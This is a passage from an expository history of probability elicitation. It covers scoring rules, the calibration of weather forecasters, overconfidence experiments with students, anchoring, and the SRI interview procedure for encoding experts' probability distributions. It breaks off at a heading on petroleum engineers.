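De Finetti used the quadratic rule to give another reason for obeying the laws of probability. The pump firm's marketing manager, who disliked unknown odds, priced her tickets as if strong demand had a probability of 0.5 and weak demand 0.3. Under the quadratic rule, her two penalties add up to 0.34 if demand is strong and 0.74 if it is weak. If she had said 0.6 and 0.4, they would have added up to 0.32 and 0.72. Her original answers do worse in both cases, so she can see that they are flawed without waiting for the sales figures. De Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities are incoherent could have chosen others with a lower total penalty whatever happened.

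Savage, who had discussed scoring rules with de Finetti for at least ten years, expected them to be useful well beyond weather forecasting. He thought that schools could use them to learn more from multiple-choice tests, and that pollsters could use them to train panels of respondents. He was most interested in how they might help people discover their own opinions. People who had experimented on themselves generally felt that frequent practice with scoring rules made them less vague and quicker to reach a number. Savage admitted that this would be hard to test, or even to state precisely.

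Savage also argued that the choice among proper rules should matter little to anyone who understood them, since the best answer is the same under all of them. The choice still matters because thinking takes effort. Suppose an analyst badly wants to know whether the home team will win a match and is only mildly curious about the chance of a tie. Savage suggested offering the respondent two contracts, one with a small payment that depends on whether there is a tie and one with a larger payment that depends on who wins if there isn't. The respondent will then put most of her effort into judging which team is likely to win.

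### When the proof fails

The proof shows that honesty gives the best expected score, but the margin can be small. A forecaster who says 0.8 while believing 0.7 raises his expected penalty by only 0.01, or $1 if the stake is $100. On any one forecast, he has a 70% chance of scoring better than if he had been honest, because exaggerating helps him whenever the event happens. After 100 such forecasts, he still has about an 11% chance of being ahead. It takes roughly 340 forecasts for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

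Scoring rules give experts hardly any incentive to report the probabilities of rare events accurately. An engineer who thinks a valve has one chance in a million of failing, but says one in a thousand, loses an expected 10 cents on a stake of $100,000. Savage considered asking experts about large numbers of similar cases instead. From a little reading, he expected about two sets of quadruplets in the next million American births. But he thought this would help little with a real expert, who would take into account that a particular mother was very young and herself a twin. The expert would then be unable to count the quadruplets in a large number of similar cases.

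Raising the stakes gives the expert a reason to think harder, but it also makes his answer depend on his attitude to risk. Suppose an engineer who has $50,000 has a logarithmic utility curve, and the firm will pay him $100,000 minus $100,000 times his quadratic penalty. He believes that the production line has a 0.9 chance of working. If he says 0.9, he gets $99,000 if it works and only $19,000 if it fails. If he says 0.83, he gets about $97,100 or $31,100. He prefers the second pair of payments, so the firm records 0.83. With stakes a hundredth as large, he would say 0.899. Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments, skilfully used, would be enough.

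Later economists looked for ways to correct the answers for risk aversion. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* fits the rule to the person's utility function, but finds that the analyst must also know everything else that shapes her attitude to uncertainty before using a proper rule to elicit her belief. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, likewise note that theorists stress the strong extra assumptions such procedures need.

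An expert with a stake in the decision is harder to deal with. Suppose the pump firm's marketing manager believes the probability of strong demand is 0.5, and knows that the owners will launch only if she says more than 0.615. Whether or not the firm launches, it will learn the true state of demand from a rival's sales of a similar pump. With $10,000 at stake under the quadratic rule, saying 0.62 instead of 0.5 costs her an expected $144. If a launch is worth more than that to her, she has a reason to say 0.62.

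Whether the firm learns the truth usually depends on what it decides. Savage gave the example of a geologist who advises an oil company on whether to drill. If he says that the hole will be dry and the company believes him, it never finds out whether he was right, so it can't score him. The same problem arises when a surgeon advises against an operation or a college turns away a student.

Savage saw a partial remedy in giving the expert a small share of the profits and losses, provided the company will act on his probabilities. The expert then has no reason to mislead the company, even about wells it never drills. But he also has no reason to be exact. If the company would drill at any probability above 0.3, he gains nothing by distinguishing 0.5 from 0.8. Savage added that an expert may care more about appearing worthy of promotion than about being right.

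The remedy also requires both sides to have the same attitude to risk. At a probability of 0.5, the pump launch has an expected value of $800,000, so a 1% share is worth $8,000 on average to the marketing manager. Because she can easily afford her part of any loss, she would want the firm to launch. The owners could lose half of what they have and would not want to launch, so the share would give her a reason to exaggerate the chance of success.

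### Rain forecasts in the United States

Weather forecasters avoid most of these difficulties. They can't change the weather, they see the outcome whatever they advise, and they can check hundreds of forecasts a year. Meteorologists therefore provided the first large test of how well working experts can judge probabilities.

Weather forecasters had begun stating their confidence in their forecasts long before Brier. W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, gave each of his forecasts a number showing how much he trusted it, and in 1906 he reported on 1,951 of them. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the forecasts he rated almost certain came true, as did 93.8% of those he gave normal probability and 78.7% of those he called doubtful. He could clearly tell his better forecasts from his worse ones, but few readers would guess that "doubtful" meant a nearly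 80% chance of being right.

The first American results were mixed. In 1951 eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 twelve-hour rain forecasts, and their figures were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the forecasters naturally hedged, since people more readily forgive a forecast of rain that doesn't come than a failure to warn of rain that does. A 1962 study of 4,138 rain forecasts found overconfidence. It rained more often than forecasters said when they gave low probabilities, and less often when they gave high ones.

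In 1965 the national weather service began to include probabilities of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. The largest body of results covers April 1967 to March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of these results, more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three periods ahead. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast and 5 points for the third period. The forecasters knew less about the more distant period, but they allowed for this by giving fewer high probabilities.

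Forecasters made these forecasts as part of their ordinary work, and no experimenter chose the questions. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) notes that the weather service graded its rain probabilities with a slightly modified version of Brier's rule.

### Temperature ranges in Denver

A rain forecast needs only one probability, but a temperature, like first-year sales, can take many values. Murphy and Robert Winkler, who had earlier compared ways of eliciting an opinion about a proportion, tested whether forecasters could give good ranges. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment in which four experienced forecasters in Denver made 254 forecasts of the day's high or the night's low between August 1972 and March 1973.

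Two of the four forecasters used nearly the same fractile method that Schlaifer and Raiffa taught. They named a median, then made two equal-odds splits on each side of it, which gave a 50% range and a 75% range. The other two also named a median, but then gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a 5°F range centred on it, and the probability for a 9°F range.

| Method | Range | Stated probability | Temperatures inside the range |
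|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability (132 forecasts) | 6.2°F wide on average | 50% | 45% |
| Fixed probability (132 forecasts) | 11.7°F wide on average | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed width (122 forecasts) | 5°F | 60% on average | 46% |
| Fixed width (122 forecasts) | 9°F | 80% on average | 66% |

The fractile answers were very good. The narrower range contained 45% of the temperatures, and a perfectly calibrated person making 132 forecasts would quite often do that badly by chance. The misses were fairly evenly spread, with 26% of the temperatures below the range and 29% above it.

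The two men with fixed ranges were overconfident by 14 points on both. Their 5°F ranges contained about as many temperatures as the other pair's 6.2°F ranges, so they seem to have known as much about the weather but been more confident. Asking for a range with a given probability may therefore work better than asking for the probability of a given range. But only two men used each method, so the difference may be due to the men rather than the method. The fixed ranges also had to be symmetrical about the median, while only about half of the other pair's 50% ranges were.

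The forecasters were well calibrated, but Murphy and Winkler found only weak evidence that they could tell which days were harder to forecast. If they could, their medians should have been further from the actual value on the days when they gave wide ranges.

### A question the forecasters had not practised

Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis took part in another of their experiments between November 1972 and March 1973. Whoever was on public forecasting duty gave the probability of measurable rain at five particular gauges, the average probability for the metropolitan area, the share of the area he expected to get rain, and the probability of rain somewhere in the area. They produced 770 sets of forecasts in total.

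The average probability and the expected share of the area are mathematically the same number, and the forecasters gave equal figures for them 93% of the time. They did much worse on the probability of rain somewhere in the area. This can't be lower than the probability at the gauge most likely to get rain, because rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, but the forecasters gave a lower figure on 59 occasions. They gave equal figures on another 685, which is coherent only if it could never rain anywhere in the area without also raining at that gauge. They gave a higher figure for rain somewhere in the area on just 26 occasions.

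These forecasters gave rain probabilities for a living, yet they still went wrong when the question changed slightly. Their skill was apparently limited to the kind of question they answered every day, and they could not extend it to other questions by reasoning about probability in general. A well-calibrated weather forecaster may therefore be poorly calibrated about pump sales.

### Why forecasters did so well

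Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the rain and temperature results that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities of both. Most other people were overconfident, at least in laboratory tests of their general knowledge.

Murphy attributed the good rain record of 1967–68 to practice, because forecasters had by then been using probabilities for longer than at the time of the earlier studies. He also thought it mattered that these forecasts were part of their regular job, while some of the other results came from experiments or from events for which forecasters did not usually give probabilities. The records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. In a later experiment, forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle gave 7,188 rain probabilities before and after seeing a computer's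 prediction, and their probabilities were again too high.

Practice helps only if people find out how they did. A weather forecaster who says in the morning that the probability of rain is 0.7 knows by the next day whether it rained. As Dawid remarked, he makes each forecast knowing how the last one turned out, rather than writing out the whole year's forecasts in advance. A marketing manager who forecasts first-year sales has to wait a year for the result, and by then she may have forgotten why she gave a probability of 0.6.

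The forecaster also starts from a base rate. Even if he knows nothing about tomorrow's weather, he can look up how often it rains at that time of year and use that frequency as his forecast, which will make him roughly calibrated without any skill. The pump firm's manager has no table of past launches of such pumps to consult.

Even when rain was measured with a gauge, the definition of rain mattered. In Hartford, Connecticut, nobody was sure whether forecasters meant to count a trace, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. Winkler and Murphy analysed more than 6,000 forecasts both ways. The probabilities for six-hour periods were very well calibrated when traces counted as rain, but too high when they did not. Those for twelve-hour periods were very well calibrated without traces, but too low with them. Business outcomes are often vaguer, and if nobody has written down what counts as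 "strong demand", the manager and the owners can disagree afterwards about whether she was right.

Weather forecasters have all these advantages at once, so their record can't show which matters most. The large number of forecasts is the hardest to reproduce elsewhere. A forecaster who gives two rain probabilities on each of 170 shifts has 340 in a year, about as many as it takes to tell an honest 0.7 from a 0.8 given out of habit. A marketing manager who judges ten launches a year would need 34 years to make that many judgments.

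## Overconfidence measured and an interview designed to reduce it, 1968 to 1978

An experimenter can avoid the 34-year wait by asking about quantities whose true values are already on record. People who do not know these values are as uncertain about them as about next year's sales, and a class of students can supply hundreds of answers in an afternoon. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, used this method to study how well untrained people assess uncertain quantities, which mistakes they repeat and whether teaching helps. The paper had circulated as a manuscript since 1969, and Lichtenstein and colleagues called it "the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making".

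### The Harvard students

The people in these experiments were not working experts but students taking courses given by the Harvard Business School, and all of them knew the basics of decision analysis. They used the fractile method, giving the 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 fractiles of each quantity and then a low and a high extreme. One question asked what proportion of the students answering the questionnaire preferred bourbon to Scotch. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a later classroom version, students learn that the median salary of a Boston Red Sox player was $1 million in 1998 and give fractiles for the median in 2008.

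In the first experiment, four groups answered the same kinds of questions but had different instructions for the extremes.

| Extremes requested | Sets of answers | True values outside the extremes | Share expected with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 700 | 47% | 0% |
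| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 700 | 38% | no exact figure |

If the students had been perfectly calibrated, about one true value in 500 sets of answers would have fallen outside their 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles, but about 200 did. The four rates are so similar that the students seem to have given roughly the same pair of figures whether they were asked for one chance in a hundred, one in a thousand or the limits of what was possible.

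The interquartile ranges were also too narrow. Overall, twice as many true values fell outside them as inside. To check whether the students were only bad at judging extremes, Alpert and Raiffa took a few students' answers about proportions, fitted a beta distribution to the three middle fractiles, and used its extremes instead of the students' own. There were just as many surprises, so the middle fractiles were part of the problem.

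Each student answered only about ten questions, and many students answered the same ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a few deceptive questions can distort the results of such an experiment. The results here did depend a good deal on the question. On two questions about the students' own group, like the one about bourbon, the interquartile ranges contained 58% of the true values, and only 17% fell outside the extremes. If the ranges contained a third of the true values across all ten questions, they must have contained about 27% on the other eight.

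Other researchers got similar results with other questions. Hession and McCarthy asked 37 graduate students about 55 quantities, and only 25% of the true values fell inside the interquartile ranges, while 47% were surprises. Dalkey and Brown found that the true value fell inside the interquartile range in 31% of 1,218 cases.

Raiffa recalled that the ranges given by the experts he and Schlaifer interviewed also caught about a third of the true values. If he was right, engineers judging their own products were about as overconfident as students answering a questionnaire. But his recollection is weak evidence, because he was writing more than thirty years after the manuscript and may have been remembering the students, whose figures he had published, unlike the experts'. In Fienberg's interview, he mentioned a doctoral student's work on overconfidence and then immediately said that experts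 "were surprised a surprising number of times".

### What feedback changed

Alpert and Raiffa then tried to teach three more groups to do better. After assessing ten quantities, the students received a long report on their results, an explanation, and a plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" They were then asked to assess ten new quantities. Two groups came entirely from the Business School, and the third took a decision analysis course meant for students from other departments.

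| | Inside the interquartile range, before | After | Outside the 0.01 to 0.99 range, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Business School groups | 33% | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Group from other departments | 36% | 43% | 21% | 9% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% |

One round of feedback removed about two thirds of the Business School students' error on the interquartile range, but they still had more than ten times as many surprises as they should have had. If the errors follow a bell curve and the new questions were no easier, both changes are about what we would expect from making every range 1.4 times as wide. The original interquartile ranges needed to be almost 1.6 times as wide, and the original extreme ranges 2.7 times as wide. So the students seem to have widened both by about the same proportion, although the plea was about the extremes.

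Longer training helped some people more. In a study by Schaefer and Borcherding, 22 university students attended four sessions, each with 18 questions about proportions in their own group, and got detailed feedback after each session. With the fractile method, surprises fell from 39% to 12%. The students also described their knowledge as an imaginary sample, which they found very difficult. Answers given this way were worse at first, with 50% surprises, but by the fourth session surprises had fallen to 6% and 48% of the true values were inside the interquartile ranges.

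Pickhardt and Wallace had less success. After five or six sessions with feedback, their two groups still had 20% and 24% surprises. Neither rewarding students with course credit nor grading their answers with a scoring rule reduced the number of surprises. These results give little support to Savage's hope that practice with scoring rules would sharpen people's judgment, though the students had far less practice than a weather forecaster.

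In another of their experiments, 32 graduate students ran a simulated factory for 17 "days" and made 51 forecasts each. Surprises fell from 32% for events three days ahead to 7% for events one day ahead, when the students knew more. But the students did not improve over the 17 days, so seeing the outcomes was apparently not enough to teach them that their ranges were too narrow.

People can also learn to give better probabilities for single statements, but the skill does not carry over well to other tasks. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with full feedback after each session. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first session's feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks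 before any training. The St. Louis weather forecasters' skill had been similarly narrow, as they went wrong on an unfamiliar question about rain.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separated feedback on people's own performance from information about the subject they were judging, and found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. A marketing manager may therefore learn more about how wide to make her ranges from a record of her past misses than from another market report.

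Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, doubted that analysts should train people to be calibrated. They showed that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go along should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose the marketing manager gives interquartile ranges for sales in 20 regions. If sales everywhere depend on the economy, a recession could push nearly all of them below her ranges, even if each range was reasonable. Telling her to widen her ranges after such a year might be a mistake. But this hardly explains the Harvard results, because a bad year would not change the answers to questions about drinks and other recorded facts. Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves thought the general finding of overconfidence probably held.

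### Anchoring on a first guess

The best-known explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from one figure and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. After seeing the number, which obviously had nothing to do with the answer, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

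Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether people who work outwards from their own best guess treat it as an anchor. They used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, or a 10% chance of being too low. The events they gave a 10% chance happened about 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and gave odds on whether the true quantity was above or below each one. Odds of about 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's judgments, but the median answer was 3 to 1. Events to which the second group gave an average probability of 0.34 happened 26% of the time, so this group was slightly underconfident. They had no need to start from a best guess, and may have started from even odds instead.

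Pitz found another sign that the best guess has too much influence. Six people divided the possible values of each quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely, and a few days later chose among bets on those parts. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part. Since their middle parts were too narrow, they would have done better to bet on the outer ones.

Selvidge's result on the order of questions gives less support to anchoring. If people anchor on the middle fractiles and set the extremes too close to them, they should do better when they give the extremes first. Selvidge found the opposite. When people gave the extremes first, 16% of true values were surprises, compared with 8% when they gave the middle fractiles first. Her result does not rule anchoring out, because people can think of a best guess before anyone asks for it, but it suggests that changing the order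 of the questions does not reliably reduce overconfidence.

### Random error

In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that people can look overconfident merely because their answers contain random error. Suppose the manager's evidence never justifies a probability above 0.8, but she reports a figure 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low at random. Whenever she says 0.9, the right figure is 0.8, so she looks overconfident at the top of the scale. But her answers average 0.8 across all the events for which 0.8 is right.

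Random error also affects ranges. Suppose half of the manager's ranges are 0.5 times as wide as they should be and the rest are 1.5 times as wide. Her interquartile ranges will contain 48% of the true values, close to the correct 50%, but 12% of the values will be surprises, falling outside her extremes. If her ranges are the right width but her medians have random errors as large as the uncertainty she allows for, her interquartile ranges will contain only 37% of the true values, and 10% will be surprises. With both kinds of error, the figures are 36% and 21%. Errors of this size could explain most of the shortfall in the Harvard students' interquartile ranges, but only about half of their surprises.

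In 2004, the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that variation in the width of people's ranges caused some overconfidence. The main cause, however, was that the ranges were generally too narrow given what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

### The form of the question

Soll and Klayman also found that people gave wider and better ranges when they named a low value and a high value in separate steps than when they gave a range in one step. People may recall different evidence for each question. When the manager thinks about low sales she may remember a price war, and when she thinks about high sales she may remember the irrigation company.

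Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards had found even larger differences in 1975. Groups of seven to nine students answered questions about 20 quantities. Students in the fractile group named the values, while other groups gave probabilities or odds for values the experimenters had chosen, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people.

| What people gave | Inside the interquartile range | Surprises |
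|---|---|---|
| Values for stated fractiles | 42% | 34% |
| Values for stated odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for stated values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for stated values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |

An experimenter who asks about five stated values for the population of Canada shows roughly what range he thinks is plausible, which can help a person who knows nothing about Canada. An analyst asking about a new pump knows less than the expert and cannot help her in this way. By contrast, the two Denver weather forecasters who gave fractiles had done better than the two who used fixed ranges.

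People seem to be more overconfident when they draw a density than when they divide the possible values into equally likely parts. Barclay and Peterson asked 70 students at the Defense Intelligence School for the most likely value of each of ten quantities and for the values on either side that were half as likely. For most distributions, about 75% of true values should fall between the two outer points, but only 39% did. When the same students divided the possible values into three equally likely parts, the middle part contained 29% of the true values, close to the expected 33%.

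Other changes of format made little difference to overconfidence. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) describes a procedure in which people compared how much they knew about different questions and had less need to produce numbers. They were about as overconfident as people in earlier experiments, so the difficulty of turning a feeling into a number is probably not the main cause.

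### Failing to imagine being wrong

The psychologist Don Moore offered a broader explanation in 2023. He argued that people are too sure of their judgments because they neglect the ways they could be wrong, which are often too many to consider. This would explain why the form of the question matters so much, since some forms bring more of those ways to mind.

In a 1973 study that fits this account, Brown asked 31 people about 14 quantities and gave them extensive historical data for each. For the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they had every quarterly figure from March 1962 to June 1970. Even so, 42% of the true values were surprises. For 11 of the questions, they could have avoided surprises by using the lowest and highest figures in the data as their extremes. Instead, they trusted their own ideas about what would happen next and apparently gave little thought to whether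 those ideas might be wrong.

Knowledge also affects the result. Pitz asked people to divide the possible values into three equally likely parts and counted how often the true value fell in the middle part. It did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, about whom they presumably knew most. People were underconfident about the ages, since 47% is more than the expected third. Moore's account is consistent with this, because there are fewer ways to be badly wrong about a famous person's age, but it doesn't predict where overconfidence will turn into underconfidence.

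### Widening the ranges by a fixed factor

An analyst might widen an expert's ranges himself instead of trying to reduce her overconfidence. If ranges meant to contain half of the true values contain only a third, the correction is to widen them by 57%. This figure comes from the bell curve, on which the central third extends 0.43 standard deviations on each side of the middle and the central half extends 0.67, about 1.57 times as far. The expert should first give whatever range seems reasonable, without allowing for her own overconfidence, and the analyst should then apply the factor.

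For quantities that cannot be negative, it is better to widen a range on a logarithmic scale. The pump firm's marketing manager gave a range of 4,000 to 9,000 pumps. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is the square root of 4,000 × 9,000, or 6,000, and each end differs from it by a factor of 1.5. Making the range one and a half times as wide on this scale means raising that factor to the power 1.5, which gives 1.84. Dividing and multiplying 6,000 by 1.84 gives a new range of about 3,300 to 11,000 pumps.

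The correction hardly changes the probability of selling at least 5,200 pumps, which falls from about 59% to 56%. It matters much more for the extremes. The probability of selling fewer than 1,500 rises from about 1% to 6%, which is an important difference for a firm that would go bankrupt at that level.

The factor is based on an average, and many people are far from average. Suppose one manager's interquartile ranges contain 50% of the true values and another's contain 17%, for an average of about a third. After the analyst widens both sets of ranges by a factor of 1.57, the first manager's contain 71% and the second's 26%. The average is now close to the correct 50%, but the first manager has become underconfident and the second is still badly overconfident. Alpert and Raiffa remarked that simply telling people to spread their ranges was not good enough when individuals and questions varied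 so much.

An analyst also can't easily tell whether an expert has already made the correction. After feedback, the Business School students' ranges contained 44% of the true values. Widening these ranges by another 57% would have raised the figure to 64%. The same 57% would have been far too little for their original extreme ranges, which needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Extreme ranges need even more widening if large errors are more common than on a bell curve, as they often are.

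An analyst can avoid some of these problems by calculating a factor from one expert's own record, as long as the expert keeps judging the same sort of quantity. Most experts in the 1970s had no such record, so consultants tried to improve the answers during the interview.

### The Stanford interview

The Decision Analysis Group at SRI in California developed the best-known interview of this kind. Carl Spetzler, who had earlier questioned 36 executives about risk, wrote a first version with Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein for a private client in 1973, and the two published an article about it in 1975. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes the later procedure in detail. Kahneman and Tversky advised the group, and most of the manual's chapter on biases draws on their work.

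The SRI group used "bias" for any gap between an expert's answers and what she really knows. Motivational biases arise because she stands to gain from certain answers, and cognitive biases arise from the way she thinks. Either kind can shift her whole range up or down or make it too narrow. The definition assumes that she already has a judgment to report, whereas Winkler had thought that the questions help her construct one. In practice the SRI interviewers also did much to help the expert construct a judgment, since they spent much of the interview getting her to think of things she had not considered.

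The interview has five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. It usually takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the three stages before encoding take longer than the encoding.

### Motivating and structuring

In the motivating stage, the interviewer explains why the firm wants a probability distribution rather than a single figure, and openly discusses what the expert might gain or lose from her answers. A sales manager may give a low forecast so that he looks good when sales exceed it. A project manager may give a high one to protect his funding. Other experts may hide their uncertainty because they think someone in their position ought to know. The interviewer points out that a distribution does not commit anyone to a particular result, and talks about causes outside the expert's control, such as what competitors may do.

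This stage addresses motivational bias only through persuasion, so an expert who gains from a launch still has a reason to exaggerate. The interviewer may at least notice this incentive, or hear, for instance, that the expert is anxious not to overestimate, and choose later questions accordingly.

Structuring means defining the quantity so that everyone understands it in the same way. The group tested a definition by asking whether a clairvoyant could state the value without further clarification. She would need to know the kind of wheat, the quantity, the date and the exchange before she could give "the price of wheat in 1980", but she could give the closing price of 10,000 bushels on the Chicago exchange on June 30, 1980.

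The interviewer also looks for unstated assumptions. An expert may leave out strikes, price controls or a war because she does not think it is her job to predict them, and then not be surprised when one of them pushes the result outside her range. If sales depend heavily on whether a rival brings out a similar pump, the interviewer can ask for two distributions, one with the rival's pump and one without. Finally, the expert chooses her own units. The group found that a scale in millions of dollars usually led to underestimates if the true figure was likely to be in billions.

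### Conditioning

Conditioning comes closest to addressing overconfidence directly. The interviewer tries to draw out everything relevant that the expert knows before asking for any probabilities.

He begins by balancing specific information about the case at hand, such as the new pump's low price and clever valve, with general information about similar cases, such as how earlier pumps sold. Staël von Holstein and Matheson thought that neglecting general information might be the most important error in intuitive judgment. It mainly shifts the whole range. An expert impressed by the pump's design may expect record sales, although many products that impressed people have failed.

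The remedy is to move the estimate back towards the average of similar cases, and further when the specific information is a poor guide. Suppose the manager's first impression is that the pump will sell 9,000 units, and comparable pumps sold 5,000 on average. If such impressions have captured about 40% of the differences between products in the past, her estimate should be 5,000 + 0.4 × 4,000, or 6,600. The interviewer can explain this without arithmetic by telling her that "things are rarely as good as one hopes nor as bad as one fears". The method needs a set of similar cases, which may not exist when forecasting oil prices decades ahead.

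People can also give new evidence too much weight. One company expected high demand for a product, ran a market test with a slightly unfavourable result, and then forecast low demand, even though similar tests had been inaccurate. An interviewer can ask for the probability of high demand before the test and the probability of the test result at each level of demand, then combine them using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the pump firm's regional trial had a 0.6 chance of going well if demand was strong and a 0.5 chance if it was weak. If the probability of strong demand was 0.60 before the trial, a bad result should lower it only to 0.55.

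The next step is meant to counter anchoring, availability and unstated assumptions. Availability is the tendency to consider an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The interviewer names an extreme result, say first-year sales of 1,000 pumps, and asks the expert to imagine that it has happened and explain why. People find it surprisingly easy to explain a result once they suppose it has occurred. The manager may think of a rival's price cut, a faulty seal or a drought that ruins her customers. The interviewer then asks how likely she thinks sales are to fall outside the extremes.

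Describing a disaster vividly could make the manager too pessimistic, because people tend to believe a coherent story more than they should, even when it depends on a chain of unlikely events. The interviewer should therefore also ask for an equally convincing account of success.

For plans, he asks the expert to list the outside events that could disrupt them. Each event may be unlikely enough to ignore, but the chance that at least one happens can be large. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of delaying the production line, the chance of a delay is about 40%.

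### Encoding with the probability wheel

The interviewer now asks for probabilities for the first time, usually with a probability wheel, which replaces the urn in a reference lottery. The wheel is a disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, one blue and one orange, whose sizes he can change. He might first ask the marketing manager whether sales of no more than 7,500 pumps are more or less likely than the pointer landing on orange. He starts with an orange sector that is obviously too small, then tries one that is obviously too large, so that the first choices are easy. If she finds the two events equally likely when orange covers 65% of the wheel, her probability is 0.65.

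Staël von Holstein and Matheson preferred the wheel to an urn because people found it easier to picture. The wheel also shows the probability that an event will not happen alongside the probability that it will. People cannot easily tell very small sectors apart, so the wheel works best for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For rarer events, the interviewer can ask whether the chance is more like 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, or compare it with the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, which is about 1 in 1,000.

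The interviewer repeats the procedure for five to ten sales figures in no obvious order. He plots each answer but hides the graph from the expert, who might otherwise choose her later answers to make a smooth curve. Most importantly, he asks for the median and quartiles only afterwards, as a check. The Harvard analysts had started with the median and worked outwards, but the SRI group thought that this would anchor the later answers. The quartiles were often too close together compared with the answers from the wheel, and the interviewer then asked the expert to reconcile the two sets of answers.

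Seaver and his colleagues' results support asking for the probabilities of stated values, though their students did not use a wheel. The interviewer has to choose those values, and a poor choice could suggest an answer to the expert. This may be one reason the group did the conditioning first, when the expert could reveal her own idea of the extremes.

### Verifying

In the last stage, the interviewer draws a curve through the answers and shows the expert what it implies. In one of the group's examples, an expert judged how many tanks a country would have in use in five years. His curve gave a probability of 0.27 to a number between 400 and 600 and 0.31 to one between 1,000 and 1,200, but only 0.17 to the wider range between 600 and 1,000. The interviewer has to ask if this is a mistake or if the expert thinks the number depends on whether the tank works only in the desert or also in the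 tropics.

He then offers pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right. If the curve gives a 0.65 probability to sales of no more than 1,400 units, the expert should not mind whether she bets on that or on orange coming up on a wheel that is 65% orange. If she prefers one of the bets, they revise the curve.

Verifying catches inconsistencies and misunderstandings, but it may not reduce overconfidence. The interviewer also asks whether the expert would rather bet that the true value is inside or outside her interquartile range. Hession and McCarthy had urged their students to make a similar check, to make sure the range contained half of the probability. Most of those who changed their answers after the check made the range narrower. The students' ranges were among the worst in any of these studies, containing only a quarter of the true values.

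### Evidence that the interview works

Staël von Holstein and his colleagues relied mainly on their consulting experience, together with experiments on particular biases. He and Matheson considered most of the laboratory research too simple to apply to real interviews. They had good reason, because students answering almanac questions have no budget to protect and nobody to help them think. But persuading an expert to widen her range does not show that the wider range is right, and consultants seldom collected enough outcomes to check.

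Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned experts to the full interview or to plain fractile questions and compared their calibration. Controlled experiments do support some parts of the interview. In 1980, for instance, Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people became better calibrated when they had to write down a reason their chosen answer might be wrong. The SRI interviewer asks for something similar when he has the expert explain an extreme result. However, the participants in the 1980 study answered general-knowledge questions and judged single answers rather than ranges.

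A proper test of the interview would take a lot of experts' time. Suppose plain questions produce interquartile ranges that contain 33% of the true values, and the interview raises this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an improvement, researchers would need about 130 unrelated quantities in each group. At an hour per interview, the interview group alone would take 130 hours, and researchers would then have to wait for the outcomes.

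## Early tests of engineers, market analysts and research managers against outcomes

An engineer could reasonably dismiss the quiz results, because the quizzes asked about facts such as the population of Canada, and he might know better how far to trust his judgment about pumps. From the late 1960s researchers began to compare predictions by engineers, bankers and research managers with what happened. These tests were much smaller than the weather service's records, and in some of them every forecast concerned the same event or the same few months.

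### Working times in engineering projects

PERT, the Navy's scheduling method, had made written time estimates routine in large engineering projects. In 1967 William King and Talmadge Wilson used past estimates to test an assumption behind such planning, that engineers judge the length of a task more accurately as its starting date approaches. They found no improvement. If that holds generally, a manager gains little by asking for new estimates every month before the work begins.

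Time estimates are hard to test because an estimate can affect how long the work takes. Suppose half of a firm's tasks would otherwise take five months and the other half nine. An engineer who estimates seven months for each is right on average. But if the people on the shorter tasks slow down to fill the time, the average rises to eight months, and the engineer appears to have been too optimistic. An engineer who works nights to meet his own estimate will look like a good forecaster.

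An average overrun also can't show whether stated probabilities were accurate. PERT's pessimistic time is easier to check, because only about three tasks in 300 should run past it. If 30 do, the engineers' ranges were too narrow.

### Petroleum engineers
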